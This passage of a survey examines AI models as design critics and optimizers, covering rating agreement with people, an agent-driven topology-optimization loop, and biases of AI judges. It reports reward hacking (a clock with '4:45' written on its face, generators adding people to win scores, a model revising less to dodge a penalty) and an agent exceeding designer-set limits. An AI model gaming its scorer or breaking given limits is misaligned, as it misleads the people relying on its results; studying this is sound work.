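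These correlations are consistent with the poor results on preference tests. The pictures in the creativity study depicted many different ideas, whereas a preference test usually compares alternatives that have the same purpose and may differ only in a detail or a phrase.

An older study suggests when a model can stand in for a group of participants. In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of six published studies in which people had rated charts, using GPT-4V as the rater instead. They checked 17 of the original conclusions. Five outside experts also read how each experiment worked, predicted its outcome where they could and stated their confidence.

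GPT-4V's ratings fully supported three of the five conclusions for which the experts had high confidence, but only one of the other twelve. If confidence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. One of the fully supported conclusions was that people see a worse fit when data points scatter more widely around a line. The ratings did not fully support any of the four conclusions from a study of textures in charts, which included questions of aesthetics.

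GPT-4V was therefore most reliable where experts could already predict the answer. That may help a designer who has no expert to ask, but it helps little with the uncertain questions that make a test worth running. GPT-4V also failed to reproduce the differences among members of the public. Shao and colleagues gave it 24 profiles that differed in age, gender, identity and education, and its ratings barely changed. Newer models may predict more of the uncertain results, but GPT-4.1 failed similarly when given descriptions of individuals, which suggests that the lack of variety was not unique to GPT-4V.

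### One artist's favourites

Averaging many people's ratings smooths out their individual preferences, but a designer with a particular look in mind wants a critic that follows the designer's own. Krol and McCormack tested a model in this role in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, working with an artist who makes abstract line drawings with custom software. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 drawings. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, then compared all 4,950 possible pairs. The artist wrote its prompt, which told it to judge as an experienced critic of abstract art.

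The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80. Yet only one drawing appeared in both top tens, and none appeared in both top fives.

A critic can reach a high rank correlation without sharing much of the artist's taste. If it separated the better half of the drawings from the worse half but ordered each half at random, its rank correlation would be about 0.75, and its top ten would share only two drawings with the artist's on average. The 100 drawings were a mix of curated examples and random ones, many of them messy, so separating good from bad was probably the easy part. Qwen3-VL-8B could filter out the failures for this artist, but it couldn't choose the drawings for an exhibition.

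The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when the model had to describe both drawings and briefly give a reason before choosing. But the prompt contained nothing about the artist's preferences, and the artist found the models too general. Krol and McCormack conclude that such critics need to adapt to the individual. Their evidence comes from one artist and a small model, and a stronger model that had seen some of the artist's favourites might do better.

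### When models agree with each other

Human ratings are expensive, so a designer might instead ask several models and trust the answer if they agree. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, measured how much models agree on the feelings a shape conveys. Agreement also matters for design software that lets users ask for a "more elegant" chair, because the result may depend on which model the software uses.

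The researchers took 4,950 digital objects in ten categories, including chairs, jars and bookshelves, and rendered them in plain grey from eight angles so that only the shape could matter. They used six vision-language models that turn pictures and words into vectors, or lists of numbers, that a program can compare. For a pair of opposite adjectives such as "elegant" and "messy", an object's score is

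s = e · (t₁ − t₂) / ‖t₁ − t₂‖

Here e is the object's vector, averaged over the eight views and scaled to length 1, and t₁ and t₂ are the vectors for the two words. A higher score means the object is closer to the elegant end. Bux and colleagues ranked the objects in a category by each model's scores and calculated the average rank correlation between the models.

| Kind of adjective pair | Example | Average correlation between models |
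|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 |
| Feel of the shape | elegant–messy | 0.36 |
| Unrelated to shape | loud–quiet | 0.14 |

The models agreed about feel almost as much as about geometry, but agreement varied by object. For "luxurious" and "cheap", the correlation was 0.47 for jars and 0.10 for bookshelves, which is below the average for unrelated adjectives. Agreement was higher when the objects in a category differed in the quality the adjectives described. Clocks, for example, differ a lot in shape, but mostly in ways that have little to do with feel. The researchers propose that software offer a control only where agreement is clearly above the level for unrelated adjectives.

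The audit included no human ratings, and Bux and colleagues state that agreement between models does not imply agreement with people. For example, the models' rankings were slightly similar even for pairs of adjectives unrelated to the object, such as "loud" and "quiet" for a grey, motionless chair. When the researchers replaced the words with random directions, the correlation was close to zero. The models evidently share some associations with the words, perhaps because they learned from overlapping web material.

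Agreement between models puts an upper limit on how well they can match people, but no useful lower limit. If six rankings have an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with any other ranking, including people's, is at most

√((1 + 5r) / 6)

For r = 0.36, the limit is 0.68, but the real figure could be zero if the models share an association that people don't have. For luxurious bookshelves, where r = 0.10, the limit is 0.50. There is therefore good reason to distrust a control when models disagree about it, and even when they agree, that only justifies testing it on people.

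Averaging the nine scores from the three judges in *FigmaEval* likewise reduces random errors but keeps any error that all three models make. The reason to trust that panel is the designers' blind comparisons, which would have exposed a shared error if it often changed which design scored higher.

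## Steering a search with a model's scores

The critics in the last two sections scored designs that already existed. A score can also decide what a program designs next, in a loop of four steps:

1. A program generates a design.
2. It renders the design as one or more pictures.
3. A critic scores the pictures, often with a written reason.
4. A program or another model revises the design, or the settings that produced it, and the loop starts again.

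Bayesian optimization runs in a similar loop, but each of its guesses meets a real test. Here the only test is the critic's opinion.

Two papers from 2023 introduced this use of a model's judgment for open-ended searches, which look for a variety of good results instead of a single best one. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* searches for short texts and stores them in a grid, where each cell stands for a kind of story, such as a romance with a tragic ending. A language model writes a variation on a stored story, rates its quality and classifies its kind. The program keeps the variation if it is rated higher than the story already in that cell. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues had language models choose practice tasks for a program learning to play a game. When the model classified a task as boring, such as collecting one more piece of wood than before, they cut that task's weight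 in the selection to a thousandth, because earlier formulas for novelty had rewarded endless trivial variations.

### A phone stand that branches like a tree

Stewart and colleagues built such a loop around topology optimization. In TO-Agents, the designer first describes a phone stand in full technical detail, and a solver finds a stiff shape for it. After seeing the result, the designer makes one request for a more skeletal structure that branches like a tree, and the loop then runs without human involvement.

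Topology optimization has no setting for branching, so a vision-language model, called the vision agent, has to produce it by adjusting other settings. The agent receives six views of every design so far, along with each design's settings and score. It gets no explanation of what the settings do, so it relies on what it learned in training. A second model, the judge, scores each design from 1 to 5. The vision agent is prompted to start each revision from the highest-scoring design so far, which may not be the latest. After four revisions, another agent takes the highest-scoring design, adds a base, a back support and a lip to make a phone stand, and prepares it for 3D printing.

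Three settings matter most. The volume fraction sets how much material the solver may use. The penalty p controls how the solver treats elements that are neither solid nor empty. The solver gives each element a density x between 0 and 1 and a stiffness of roughly xᵖ times that of solid material. With p = 3, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material for an eighth of the stiffness. With p = 12, it gets 1/4,096 of the stiffness, so half-dense material adds almost no stiffness and the search strongly favors distinct solid members. The filter radius sets the distance over which the solver averages densities, and a larger radius makes members thicker.

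In one of the successful runs, the settings changed as follows:

| | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume fraction | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Filter radius | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Elements along the longest side | 128 | 128 | 128 | 160 | 192 |
| Judge's score | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | below 4.5 |

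The vision agent described the original as too much like a plate. The score rose after the agent cut the material and raised the penalty, and it then pushed both settings further in every later revision. The fourth revision went too far. With only 2% of the volume to fill, the solver could form only a few main members, and the judge gave the design a lower score. Stewart and colleagues thought that this final version of the stand still met the request. The run ended there, so the agent could not respond to the lower score.

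The designer had set the volume fraction at 15%, but the agent treated it as free to change, and the last stand had less than a seventh of the original material. Taking material away can't make the stiffest possible stand any stiffer. The judge's score did not count the loss of stiffness because its instructions covered only appearance.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a good score

In another run, the agent made three changes at once in its first revision. It cut the volume fraction from 0.15 to 0.10, raised the penalty from 3 to 4, and raised the filter radius from 2 to 3, believing this would make members thinner. The first two changes helped and the third worked against them, but the overall score rose from 2 to 4, and the agent concluded that all three had been right.

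It then raised the radius to 3.5 and to 3.75, and the score dropped to 3 both times. Before the last revision, it reviewed the history, attributed the low scores to the radius and cut it to 2.5, and the new design scored well. Stewart and colleagues present this as a recovery from the mistake. But the same revision also cut the volume fraction from 0.12 to 0.05 and doubled the number of elements in each direction, so the smaller radius may not explain all of the improvement.

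A single score can't show which of several changes helped. In a third run, the score stayed at 4 for two revisions, so the agent changed six settings at once. The branches vanished, and the judge gave the result a 1 and called it "almost a monolithic shell". The agent also recovered from this by returning to an earlier design with less material.

The language model kept some of its beliefs because the score gave no evidence against them. In the same run, it halved the material's Young's modulus to get thinner members. This doubles the compliance of every possible design, so the solver still picks the same one. When the score improved for other reasons, the feedback didn't show that this change had no effect on the design.

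### How much the judge contributed

Stewart and colleagues ran the system ten times on the phone stand and ten times on a cantilever beam, which is fixed at one end. In six of the ten runs on each problem, at least one design had the branching form the designer wanted.

This way of counting is generous, because the system passes on only the design that the judge scores highest. In one of the failed runs, the judge gave its top score to a disordered structure that the designer rejected. The judge's instructions defined a good design as a complex one with a dense network of branches, and a disordered structure can be as complex as a tree-like one.

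To test whether feedback mattered, the researchers ran the phone stand task ten more times without showing the vision agent any pictures, earlier settings or scores. Only one run succeeded. If feedback made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 3% of the time. The average score fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 over the revisions, whereas with feedback it rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. The experiment removed the pictures and the history together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

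Four people also scored all the designs, following the same instructions as the judge. On the phone stand, the judge agreed with each person slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.12 to 0.16), while pairs of people agreed more closely (0.24 to 0.58). On the beam, the judge agreed with people no more than chance would predict (−0.11 to 0.02), while kappa between pairs of people was 0.22 to 0.32.

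Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts a one-point difference as a full disagreement, and 68% of the judge's beam scores were within a point of a person's. But 89% of its scores were between 2 and 4, and scores near the middle of a five-point scale are often within a point of anyone's score.

Stewart and colleagues argue that the judge is still useful for showing the direction of improvement, because its average scores were close to people's. The judge averaged 3.04 on the stand and 3.00 on the beam, while people averaged 3.15 and 2.97. Close averages are weak support for this use, because the loop relies on the judge to pick the best design within a single run.

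The beam results suggest that the loop can succeed without a good judge, since six runs succeeded although the judge's scores hardly agreed with people's. The vision agent's knowledge may explain most of this success. The agent changed the volume fraction in 35 of the 40 revisions and usually lowered it, which is the right direction for thin branches. Having several attempts in each run also helped.

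Both models were small. The vision agent was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Stronger models would probably interpret the pictures better and correctly identify what a filter radius does. But they would still choose the design with the highest score, which has its own drawback.

### Why the best-scored design disappoints

Suppose a program generates n designs and a critic picks the one with the highest score. Let q be a design's true quality and s its score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

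q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) e

Here e is the part of the quality that the score misses. It also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is independent of s. Choosing the highest s therefore reveals nothing about e, which averages 0 for the chosen design as it does for any other. This leaves

expected quality of the chosen design = ρ mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen design's score averages mₙ, but its quality averages only ρ times as much.

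| Number of designs | Average score of the chosen design | Average quality if ρ = 0.3 | Average quality if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.70 |

Suppose the quality of phone stands and the critic's scores both average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation ρ is 0.5. On average, the best-scored of 100 stands has a score of about 75 but a quality of about 62.5. That is much better than a random stand, but a designer would do about as well by judging only six stands without error and choosing the best.

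The gap between score and quality is (1 − ρ)mₙ, so it widens as the number of designs grows. A designer who generates 10,000 stands instead of 100 gets a better stand, but its score overstates its quality by more.

The real result can be worse than the formula predicts, because ρ may be lower among the best designs than in the whole collection. The critic whose ranking of 100 drawings had a correlation of 0.80 with an artist's ranking put only one of the artist's top ten drawings in its own top ten.

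### When the search finds the critic's mistakes

As long as ρ is positive, the formula never predicts that a longer search will make the chosen design worse. In practice, a longer search can make it worse. The formula assumes that all the designs come from the population in which ρ was measured, but a directed search creates new designs to score well, and these can fall outside that population.

For example, suppose that one possible stand in 10,000 looks wide and steady in the pictures but tips over, and that the critic scores it above every sound design. A random batch of 100 stands has a 1% chance of containing such a stand, and a batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A directed search can find one much sooner, because every revision starts from a high-scoring design, and any change that makes a stand look steadier than it is also raises its score.

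*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to steer an image generator with a score. Picking the best of a batch stays within the range of pictures the generator normally makes. Following the score's gradient, which shows how to change a picture to raise its score, can lead outside that range. The researchers wanted this ability because some requests need unusual pictures, such as a bicycle with square wheels.

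A critic may misjudge unusual designs because few of the examples it learns from are unusual. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation moves into regions that the critic's training data hardly covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A critic also reduces many qualities to one number, so a good design and a bad one can get the same score. If the bad one is easier to produce, the search will tend to produce it.

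Over-optimization means searching so hard for a high score that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The overshoot on the phone stand was a milder problem, because the score fell and the agent could have turned back. Over-optimization can't be detected from the score alone. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a vision-language model's predicted reward rose during training although the robot never completed its task.

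### Written answers, extra people and cartoons

Researchers can measure over-optimization best in image generation. A generator can make thousands of pictures with little computation, and many separately trained programs can score them, so researchers can optimize one score and check whether the others also improve. The image-generation studies below did not test their findings on engineering designs.

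Sabour and colleagues used an image generator that refines random noise in steps. At each step, they predicted the finished picture, asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about it, and changed the picture to make "yes" more likely. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, a larger vision-language model judged that the pictures met 76% of the criteria, compared with 58% without the search. The gain therefore extended beyond the score that the search had optimised, although the two models may share some errors.

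Generating more pictures and keeping the best also helped, with slowly diminishing returns, much as the selection formula predicts. Another generator met 65% of the criteria with 8 candidates per prompt, 71% with 64, and 74% with 256.

In one case, the prompt was for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, and the vision-language model scored pictures on whether the clock showed 4:45. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong position, and the model gave it a high score.

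Optimizing for a critic's score can also amplify the critic's small preferences. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 800,000 human comparisons of pictures. The critic was an adapted image generator rather than a vision-language model, but it did the same job. It agreed with people on about 71% of pairs across four test sets. They then trained an image generator to raise the critic's score and tracked PickScore, a separate measure of human preference.

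At first, both scores rose. As training went on, PickScore stalled or fell. People began to appear in pictures whose prompts had not mentioned any, because the critic tended to score pictures with people higher. Pictures also drifted towards an animated style unless the prompt asked for realism. A slight bias towards people may rarely matter when a critic compares two finished pictures, since other differences usually outweigh it. But a generator in training can raise its score a little on every picture by adding a person.

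*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several critics by training the same small generator on each. The generator trained on a human-preference critic made vivid, over-saturated pictures, and its scores on other measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. The one trained on an object detector, which checks that the requested things are present, made plain scenes with little else in them. So did the one trained on a language model that had been taught to check pictures against their prompts. Each generator improved on the kind of score it had trained on and got worse on others.

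With every critic, the pictures contained faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training had not removed these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such a fault. The preference critic scored the picture without the fault higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. The language model gave both pictures the same score in 149 pairs.

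The critics missed these faults, which a person would notice at once, but training still improved the pictures overall. On WISE, a separate benchmark, all the trained generators scored higher than the original on consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty.

A model can also exploit the rules of the revision loop. In *ReLook* (2025), a language model writes web pages, and a critic scores screenshots of them and returns comments. The researchers at first penalised any revision that scored lower than the previous version. The model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often.

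### Staying close, and stopping early

A common remedy is to keep the trained generator close to the original, which researchers call the reference model. The training then maximises

average score − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new generator's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each picture by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

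Liu and colleagues tried this penalty and two similar measures, one that limits the size of each update and one that keeps part of the original training goal. These steadied training and delayed the over-optimization but did not prevent it.

In this formula, β has a large effect. Suppose the critic mistakenly scores one design in 10,000 6 points higher than the rest, which all score the same. The new generator produces such designs about 4% of the time with β = 1 and about 94% of the time with β = 0.5. A large β keeps them rare, but it does the same to equally unusual designs that score 6 points more because they really are better.

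Topology optimization has no reference model, because the solver calculates each design from the settings. The nearest equivalent would be to limit the settings. The prompt for the vision agent in TO-Agents included one such limit, a filter radius of at least 1.5. The agent sometimes violated this limit, and in one run on the beam it proposed a radius of 1.0 and then 0.5. A limit in the solver's code would have prevented this.

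Stopping early is simpler. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using only scores from CLIP, a program that rates how well a picture matches a text. They also recorded two scores meant to predict human preference, HPS and HP.

| Change from the original generator | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
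|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Stopping at 200 steps would have kept nearly half of the gain in CLIP with almost no loss in the other two measures. But the CLIP row alone gives no reason to stop there, so early stopping needs a separate check on quality. In a design project, a person could provide that check by looking at the current best design every few rounds.

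Ba and colleagues object that stopping early doesn't remove the cause. They trace part of the problem to using the same target score for every prompt, although some subjects can't score as high as others. Once a picture has reached its natural limit, it can get closer to the target only by exploiting the critic. Their method generates a set of pictures for each prompt and uses the Pareto front of their scores as the target for that prompt. People preferred the results to those of other methods in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the pictures improved on all four recorded scores.

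### Better questions and a second judge

For loopholes like the one in the clock picture, Sabour and colleagues tried two solutions. They first made the question longer to rule out each trick. This worked for a few conditions, but with four or more conditions the search tended to get stuck on mediocre pictures. Splitting the question into several shorter ones worked better. The search that produced a correct clock added up the scores for three questions: whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12.

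Writing "4:45" on the face no longer helps, because each question is about the position of a hand. The method takes three times as many calls to the vision-language model and requires someone to know what makes a picture correct, which is easy for a clock but hard for a beautiful chair. For a phone stand, "Does it look steady?" could be replaced with questions about how far the base extends, but a designer who can list those questions could often write them as constraints for a solver to check.

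Adding a second critic needs no such list. If two critics each have a correlation of ρ with quality and make independent errors, their average has a correlation of

√2 ρ / √(1 + ρ²)

For ρ = 0.5, this is 0.63. The best-scored of 100 phone stands is then worth about 66 points on average, up from 62.5.

Hong and colleagues got steadier results from training on the preference critic and the object detector together than from training on either alone. But the two critics' errors were not independent. Neither reliably penalised distorted objects, so these still appeared in the pictures.

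They therefore built a critic for this fault. They gave a small vision-language model about 200 example pictures, with and without such distortions, and used a program to refine the wording of the question they asked it. The new critic picked the undistorted picture in 80% of the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing critic. Adding it to the training raised the overall WISE score in all five combinations they tested. When it was combined with the preference critic, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but beauty fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The new critic is still wrong on a fifth of the pairs, so it has weaknesses that longer training might expose.

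Ba and colleagues let the second judge intervene in training. They collected pictures from the early stages of collapse under each critic, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, used them as a reference while it monitored the training. When it detected signs of collapse, the system dropped the critic responsible and went back to an earlier version of the generator. This method might miss a new kind of failure that doesn't resemble any of the reference pictures.

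A second judge is most likely to catch the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence. In engineering, the second judge can be a program that calculates a stand's stiffness or tipping point without looking at a picture. In the LEGO benchmark, a program counted the colliding parts that the critic had overlooked. TO-Agents could also have used the solver's compliance as a check, rejecting any tree-like stand that bent too far. Stewart and colleagues did not try this, and their runs of four revisions were too short to show whether a longer search would start to favor designs that the judge wrongly scored highly.

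## Biases the model brings to a design

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error, which differs from one answer to the next, but not bias, which pushes many answers in the same direction.

Suppose a language model guesses the base depth of the phone stand, and the designer needs 55 mm. The guesses average 65 mm, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The average of n independent guesses then has an expected squared error of

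b² + σ²/n

where b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation, both 10 mm here. The typical error is about 14 mm for one guess and still 10.2 mm for the average of 25. A thousand designers who ask the same model will get bases that are, on average, 10 mm too deep.

### Filling every gap the usual way

A bias towards the usual answer can make a model's designs alike even when none of them is bad. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a screen where an administrator assigns roles to staff. The brief fixes the content, colours, navigation and components, but the paper still lists 51 sensible structures. In one, clicking a person opens a side panel, and in another it opens a separate page.

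A language model estimated how conventional each structure is. By its estimates, the most common structure has a share of only 8.3%, and two designers working independently would choose the same structure about 3% of the time. If a model always chose the most common structure, each screen would be acceptable, but the other 50 structures would never appear.

The benchmark has 80 interface tasks, each in two versions with the same purpose but a different subject and content. Fifteen current models designed a screen for every version. A program then scored how different two designs were, from 0 to 1, largely ignoring changes in wording, icons and spacing. It scored a pair that people had labelled distinct higher than a pair they had not in 85% of comparisons.

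| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Difference between the designs for a task's two versions | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Share of the brief's criteria met | 93–99% | 98% |

GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other models (0.65) but changed least between the two versions of a task (0.47), so it has a distinctive style that it applies to almost everything. When one model designed screens for two unrelated tasks, the screens differed by only 0.81 on average, less than the two human designs for a single task did.

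The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Several designers made the human screens, so the 0.90 may partly reflect differences between people, while each model's screens come from that model alone. The study also doesn't measure how much two people differ on the same brief, and it doesn't test prompts that ask for variety. Rusia and colleagues all work for Kombai, which develops AI products for interface design.

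*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar convergence in 120 interfaces from five commercial tools. The average visual distance between two tools ranged only from 0.119 to 0.151, though colours varied more. This is weaker evidence, because a narrow range shows that the tools were about equally far apart, not that they were close together. The study also has no human designs for comparison.

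### Widening the range of product ideas

In an early study of this sameness, *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Ma compared 4,000 solutions from GPT-4 with 500 from crowdworkers on five design problems. They tried eight combinations of settings and eight kinds of prompt, but the human solutions were more diverse on every problem.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's and students' ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's ideas, which were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. But GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. Rewriting all the ideas with a language model closed only 10% to 20% of the gap in diversity, so most of the similarity was in the ideas, not the wording.

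The researchers then tried to widen the range. Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between two ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| A pool from four companies' models | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas in the prompt | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, 100 ideas per conversation | 0.68 |
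| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.45 |

The last row is closest to the situation where many designers each ask a model for one idea. In a longer conversation, the model has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid repeating them. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the resulting ideas shared the same features, particularly scents.

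Generating more ideas also helped GPT-4o match the students' ideas. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.55 to 0.48, though for the student idea that was hardest to match it fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. Student ideas far from the model's tended to attract fewer buyers, so the model did not usually miss the best ones.

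The models in this study all date from February 2025 or earlier, and personas may work less well in other settings. In a writing task, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that personas with the same backgrounds as the human writers recovered at most 75.3% of the human diversity. Another approach is to have people supply the ideas while the model asks them questions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants who developed product ideas this way ended up with more diverse ideas than they started with.

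### Titanium for every product

A model can also have a fixed preference about one part of a design, such as the material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, Grandi, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed 136 professionals with experience in choosing materials. The professionals gave 10,544 scores, rating nine materials from 0 to 10 for 16 tasks, such as a heat-resistant grip for a kitchen utensil. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, the open-weight model Mixtral, and MechGPT, a model with extra training on the mechanics of materials.

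The models ranked the materials in roughly the same order as the professionals, with titanium and composites at the top and glass and wood at the bottom, but their scores varied too little with the product. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 almost regardless of the task, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The professionals' scores had a standard deviation of at least 2.85 for every material, although part of that spread comes from disagreement among them.

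The models' scores were also too high on average. Similarly, the simulated participants in the preference tests by Kuric and colleagues never disliked every option. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many standard deviations the model's scores were above the professionals' average, and the second is the average absolute error in points.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Mixtral | MechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
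| One material at a time | +0.45; 2.9 | +0.72; 3.2 | +0.18; 3.0 |
| One at a time, after two worked examples | +0.49; 3.1 | +0.50; 3.2 | +0.57; 3.3 |
| All nine materials at once | +0.38; 2.9 | +0.27; 2.9 | −0.31; 3.4 |
| One at a time, with reasoning first | +0.82; 3.5 | +0.79; 3.3 | +0.08; 3.3 |

Scoring all nine materials together clearly helped Mixtral and slightly helped GPT-4, perhaps because it encouraged comparison. MechGPT gave many zeros with this prompt. When GPT-4 and Mixtral reasoned before scoring, their scores were higher and less accurate.

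The difference of about three points that Grandi and colleagues report is an average error in either direction, although they describe it as the models scoring above the professionals. Part of that error is unavoidable, because the researchers compared each model's score with every professional's individual answer. If the professionals' scores for one question had a standard deviation of 2.5, a model that gave exactly their average would still have an average error of about two points. The study doesn't report how far a typical professional was from the others.

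The model was not always wrong when it disagreed with the professionals. GPT-4 differed from them most on elastomers (rubbery materials) for a lightweight kitchen grip, which it scored 6.2 points higher than they did. This may be sensible, since many kitchen tools have rubbery grips. Its score for wood in a lightweight underwater component, 5.5 points higher than theirs, is harder to defend.

*MSEval* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) released the survey as a benchmark. The benchmark covers only four products and broad classes of material, and leaves out project constraints such as cost and regulation. No results for later models seem to be available, so it is unclear whether these preferences persist.

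### The design that comes first

A critic can strongly prefer answers in a particular position in the prompt. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families compared pairs of written answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would change its answer half the time, so the excess has to come from a preference for a position. Overall, the judges, which are now old models, chose the first answer 78% of the time.

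Language models differ in whether they favour the first or the second option they are shown. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. They chose the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the texts, so no single correction would suit every case.

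Order also matters when judges look at pictures. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains 309 questions built from figures in computer vision papers. Each shows two to four outputs, such as edited photographs or 3D shapes, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The correct answer is the output claimed to be best in the source paper. The researchers showed six judges the options in every rotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent, picked the same picture every time on 65% of the questions. The smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, did so on 20%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

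Asking in both orders cancels a bias toward one position, but it turns conflicting answers into ties, so any real preference in those pairs is lost. Vu and colleagues instead trained the smallest judge on questions with the options in every rotation. Its accuracy on new papers rose from 50% to 61%. Averaging the untrained model's probabilities over all rotations helped almost as much, but took 2.8 calls per question.

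### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may often prefer answers from its own model family because those answers are better. To separate bias from quality, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would instead have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

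Familiarity seems to explain much of the family effect. The judges tended to favour text that they assigned a high probability, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Other studies disagree about how widespread self-preference is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good outputs. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's, and three had almost no bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the vision-language models it tested, and signs that Qwen-based models favoured one another.

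Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). A stricter rule is to keep models from judging their own work, as Kumar and colleagues (2026) do in *Enginuity*, a benchmark on engineering diagrams. Also keeping them from judging work by other models in the same family would deal with the effect that Awuni and colleagues measured.

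Using a judge from a different model family can't remove a preference that all the families share. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 percentage points across the three kinds of description, too little to distinguish from chance. Switching to a judge from another company would therefore have left a gap of at least 41 percentage points between models and people.

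### Overall liking instead of the criterion

A critic asked which phone stand is steadier might pick the one that looks better overall. To test this, Vu and colleagues removed the criterion from their questions and asked only which output was better. The six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 64%, while guessing would give 32%. When the pictures were replaced with blank ones, all six fell to about the level of guessing, so they did use the images.

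This doesn't prove that the judges ignored the criterion. The correct answer was always the paper's own method or a variant of it, which may have been the best in most respects, so even a judge that follows criteria perfectly could do well without being given one. Vu and colleagues suggest a better test, with questions in which two criteria favour different options. For example, one phone stand could be steadier and another better looking, and a good critic would change its choice when asked about looks instead of steadiness.

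Judges can be more accurate when they see the evidence that a criterion depends on. On questions where the source figure included a reference image, adding that image to the input raised the accuracy of four of the five larger judges by 5 to 10 points.

### Whose houses are normal?

What counts as usual depends on whose designs were in the training data. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 160,000 pictures from four image generators, covering ten subjects such as houses, chairs and stoves in 16 countries. A vision-language model classified what the pictures showed, and its answers matched people's on 86% of a sample of questions about appearance.

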